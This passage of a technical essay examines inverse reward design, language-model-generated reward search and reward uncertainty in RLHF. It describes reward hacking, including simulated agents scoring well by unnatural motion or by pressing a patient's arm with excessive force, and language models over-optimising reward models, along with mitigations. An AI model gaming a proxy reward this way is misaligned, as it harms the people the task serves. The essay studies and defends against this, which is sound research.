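| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, standard budget | 8 × 5 = 40 | A benchmark score or a vision-language model, depending on the method |
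| Chang and colleagues | 16 × 5 = 80 | A task metric or success rate |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 × 9 × 3 = 81 | Task performance |

Runs differ in length. A table-top search by Lee and colleagues takes 20 runs of 50 million simulated steps each, a billion in all. An IRD agent that sampled 1,000 proxies would still need between 12 and 50 times as many runs as these searches, and unlike them, it couldn't stop once it found one good reward.

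Generating more candidate reward functions helps. In a task where two robot hands manipulate a pen, Chang and colleagues reached a success rate of 0.39 with 16 candidates, 0.90 with 80 and 0.95 with 120. Later rounds of revision often add less. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and the language model mainly adjusts the coefficients after the first attempt.

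Results from different papers are hard to compare. Eureka scores 12.35 on a simulated ant task in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and 6.59 on the same task in those by Chang and colleagues, who used a different language model. The October study compared six methods using the same training setup. REvolve did best on three of four groups of tasks, and none of the others was consistently ahead. The study also tested 30 design choices, such as showing the language model more of its past attempts, and only four clearly helped.

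Comparisons with human-written rewards also need care. On a scale where the benchmark's human-written reward scores 1, the system by Chang and colleagues averages 2.49 over six tasks. But the system picks the best of 80 candidates by the same metric that the paper reports, while the human-written reward went through no such selection.

### Someone still has to define success

Most of these systems rely on a success measure that a person wrote. The reward code that trains the agent can be strange, as long as the resulting behaviour scores well on that measure. The designer no longer has to set weights, a task that many experts failed in studies of people designing rewards. But if the success measure is wrong, the search will optimise the wrong thing over dozens of training runs.

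To test this, two of the October study's researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation with the benchmark's score of 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks, 0.36 on simulated care tasks (such as scratching a patient's arm) and 0.26 on humanoid tasks.

Nine of 67 humanoid agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but two raters from the research team found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned comparable rewards. In one care task, an agent with a good score at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters are a very small sample, but pressing that hard on a patient is clearly unacceptable even without a larger survey.

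Replacing the written measure with a vision-language model leaves the designer with less to specify, but the model can only assess what is visible. Contact force doesn't show up in a video, and forward speed is hard to judge when a robot flails. The researchers found that the model had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the relevant outcome. They also found inaccurate task descriptions, and people had to spot both problems.

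Liu and colleagues saw a related problem when they removed parts of their system. The weakened versions often chose rewards that had scored well in the search but did worse in the final tests. With 81 candidates, some will score well during the search by luck.

In Carroll's example of an economy, anyone can write "keep the economy healthy" and a language model will produce plausible reward code. But picking the best of 40 simulated economies requires either a formula for a healthy economy or a judge that can recognise one, so the difficulty people have in specifying rewards remains. Language models have reduced that difficulty for tasks where a person can easily tell success from failure but can't express the difference as weights, which includes a lot of robotics.

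### One good proxy, or everything it might have meant

These systems return a single reward and usually the agent trained on it. None of them infers what else the person might have wanted, so an agent that later encounters something the simulator lacked, such as lava, has no basis for acting cautiously.

Some recent systems use the word "uncertainty" in a different sense from inverse reward design. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) measures how consistent the language model's suggestions are and uses this to skip redundant candidates and simulations. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pieces of reward code by their text and meaning to reuse the most relevant ones. Both methods make the search more efficient, but neither produces a distribution over true rewards.

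The final code is also poor evidence if read literally. The October study measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward, where 0 means both lead to the same best behaviour. On ten robot-arm tasks, three methods averaged about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. More rounds didn't bring the rewards closer. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Closeness to the benchmark's reward also barely predicted an agent's score. This matters less for IRD, which uses the resulting behaviour rather than the code itself.

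### Could a search supply the proxies that IRD needs?

None of these papers uses its training runs for inverse reward design, so the following is analysis and not a reported result.

A search already generates what IRD needs to compute Z(w). Forty runs produce 40 pieces of reward code and 40 trained agents, and recording what each agent does takes very little extra computation. Users of IRD normally have to guess what else the designer could have written. The language model helps with this because it can generate more proxies from the same description.

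But a program chose the winning reward function, using the success measure. If IRD treated that choice as Alice's, it would mostly infer what the success measure rewards, which she could have learned by reading the measure. Alice wrote the measure or the description, so IRD should treat that as the proxy and consider the other measures she might have written.

The system could also rescore the recordings of the 40 stored agents under 1,000 alternative measures and note which agent scores highest under each, without further training. Suppose Alice's measure checks only whether the package reaches the target, and the highest-scoring agent throws the package. Under a measure that also required hand contact, a different agent would have scored highest. The result would be approximate, because a search guided by a different measure would have produced different agents.

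Forty agents also provide at most 40 behaviours. If one proxy in a hundred leads to some important behaviour, 40 independent draws miss it 67% of the time, and these draws aren't independent because later candidates are based on earlier winners. The system would also need to keep its failures, because an agent that moved the package too gently to finish in time might be the best one if Alice cared mostly about the contents. Chang and colleagues keep only five rewards and list learning from failed ones as future work.

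IRD would not have protected the patient's arm, because the excessive force occurred in the training environment. As with the flower bed that Alice overlooked, someone has to measure the force and show it to her before they can rely on her approval.

### The rewards that train language models

Language models are themselves trained on proxy rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides rewards into those that people provide, directly or through demonstrations and preferences, and those that other AI models generate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Developers also use automatic checkers for mathematics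 and code, and have another model grade each answer against a rubric.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) treats a checker as a proxy for the goal, just like a learned reward model, even though a checker may look like an exact statement of the goal. Mathematics checkers typically ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer. Unit tests, which run a program on selected inputs, can't cover everything it should do.

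Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a way to train on a distribution over rewards instead of a single score. An adversary may shift the distribution towards low rewards but pays a cost for doing so. The worst result it can achieve is

r̃ = −τ log( average of exp(−r/τ) )

where the average runs over the possible rewards r for one answer, and τ sets the cost of shifting the distribution. (They call this number β, which here already means designer accuracy.) When τ is very large, the formula gives the ordinary average. As τ approaches zero, it gives the minimum, as in IRD's risk-averse planning.

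Suppose ten reward models score two answers, one suspicious and one plain. Eight give the suspicious answer 2 points and two give it −3. All ten give the plain answer 0.5. Under the formula, the plain answer's score stays at 0.5 for every τ, while the suspicious answer's score changes as follows:

| τ | Exact formula | Shortcut: mean − variance/(2τ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.22 |
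| 0.1 | −2.84 | −21.2 |

The suspicious answer ranks first at τ = 10 but not at τ = 1. Hahami and colleagues recommend the shortcut for small sets of models, although it can be far too pessimistic when τ is small. In this example it gives −21.2, even though no model gave a value below −3.

People's comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, so the same reference-point problem that spoiled Hadfield-Menell's first attempts at risk-averse planning can occur here. Designers first have to put the models on a common scale, for instance by giving a reference answer to each prompt the same score under every model.

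### What the extra uncertainty costs and achieves

The usual way to get a distribution is to train several reward models. Hahami and colleagues say that three to ten is typical, and that a variance estimate from five models has a relative error of about 71%. Another method needs less computation. It keeps one network and puts a posterior only on the last layer, where the reward is a weighted sum of the network's features. Each answer then takes one pass through the network and one extra matrix calculation.

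The last-layer method is closer to IRD. If no comparison in the training data tests some combination of features, the posterior on its weight stays as wide as the prior, just as it does for lava in IRD. An ensemble gives no such guarantee, because all its members may have learned the same mistake.

Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, but they cite earlier work in which cautious ensembles reduced reward hacking. They also cite results in which using the ensemble's minimum reward did worse than using its mean, because the ensemble was too small or its members too similar. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the reward from a small number of non-negative factors, partly to stop it from favouring answers for their length or style. They report substantially less over-optimisation than with strong baselines.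 *RewardUQ* (2026) compared uncertainty-aware reward models and found that the best method varied. It did not test them in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which one makes a trained language model safer.

Of these projects, *The Alignment Auditor* by Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) is the most like IRD. They trained a language model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then compared its outputs with those of the original model and inferred a posterior over linear rewards that could explain the difference. They updated the posterior in rounds and checked that it narrowed. They also used it to flag unfamiliar prompts, where the inferred reward was unreliable. When they trained the original model with the posterior's mean as the reward, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the classifier.

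IRD's version of MaxEnt-Z also infers rewards from the behaviour that a proxy produces. But Bou and colleagues want to recover the classifier, whereas IRD would treat it as the proxy and try to infer why someone chose it. Training on the average also discards the uncertainty, as Rob does when he maximises expected reward and crosses the lava.

Their approximation would cause another problem for a cautious agent, because it treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent. In Lavaland's reward-hacking condition, training reveals only the sum of two sensors' weights. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the evidence fixes their sum to within 0.1. An approximation of this kind would then give each weight about a fiftieth of its true variance. The agent would become confident in one way of dividing the weight between the sensors, and it would draw very few of the samples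 that lead it to avoid lava.

### Which of IRD's ingredients language-model training has

IRD needs a known training environment, a way to plan again under other rewards, and a defined set of proxies.

For single-answer tasks, developers largely have the environment, because they know which prompts they used and the state after each word is the text so far. The environment is much harder to reproduce for language models that browse websites or run programs over many steps. IRD needs the environment because it relies on the proxy having been chosen for that environment. Marklund and colleagues rule out this clue in their model by assuming that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment.

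Replanning with reinforcement learning would require a new training run for every proxy. Best-of-N selection is a substitute that takes less computation. The model writes N answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies this method and models the true reward as a weighted sum of a language model's internal features, because many reward models are a linear layer on top of such features.

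That setup would suit IRD well, although this is again analysis. A developer could generate 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and store their features. Testing 1,000 linear proxies would take 16 million dot products, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds or minutes. The answers each proxy chose would supply the feature counts used to compute Z(w). The approximation would miss any behaviour that doesn't appear in the 16,000 stored answers, including exploits that only emerge after long training.

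The set of proxies is the hardest input to supply. Possible weights for a linear reward model are easy to list, but the training procedure fitted the weights to comparisons, and nobody chose them by watching the behaviour they produced. Inferring the true reward directly from the comparisons therefore makes better use of the evidence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* presents a version of its method for rewards built from known features, but that version's advantage shrank when the true reward used features outside the list. The experimenters left it out of their language-model test because the reward there had only one feature.

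Rubrics and unit tests fit IRD's assumption about the designer better. A person writes them, looks at what the trained model does, and revises them, much as Alice does with Rob. No ready-made list of alternatives exists, but a language model could write 1,000 other rubrics for the same task. Applying them to the 16,000 stored answers would take 16 million gradings. At one second each, that is about 185 days for one machine, though many machines could share the work.
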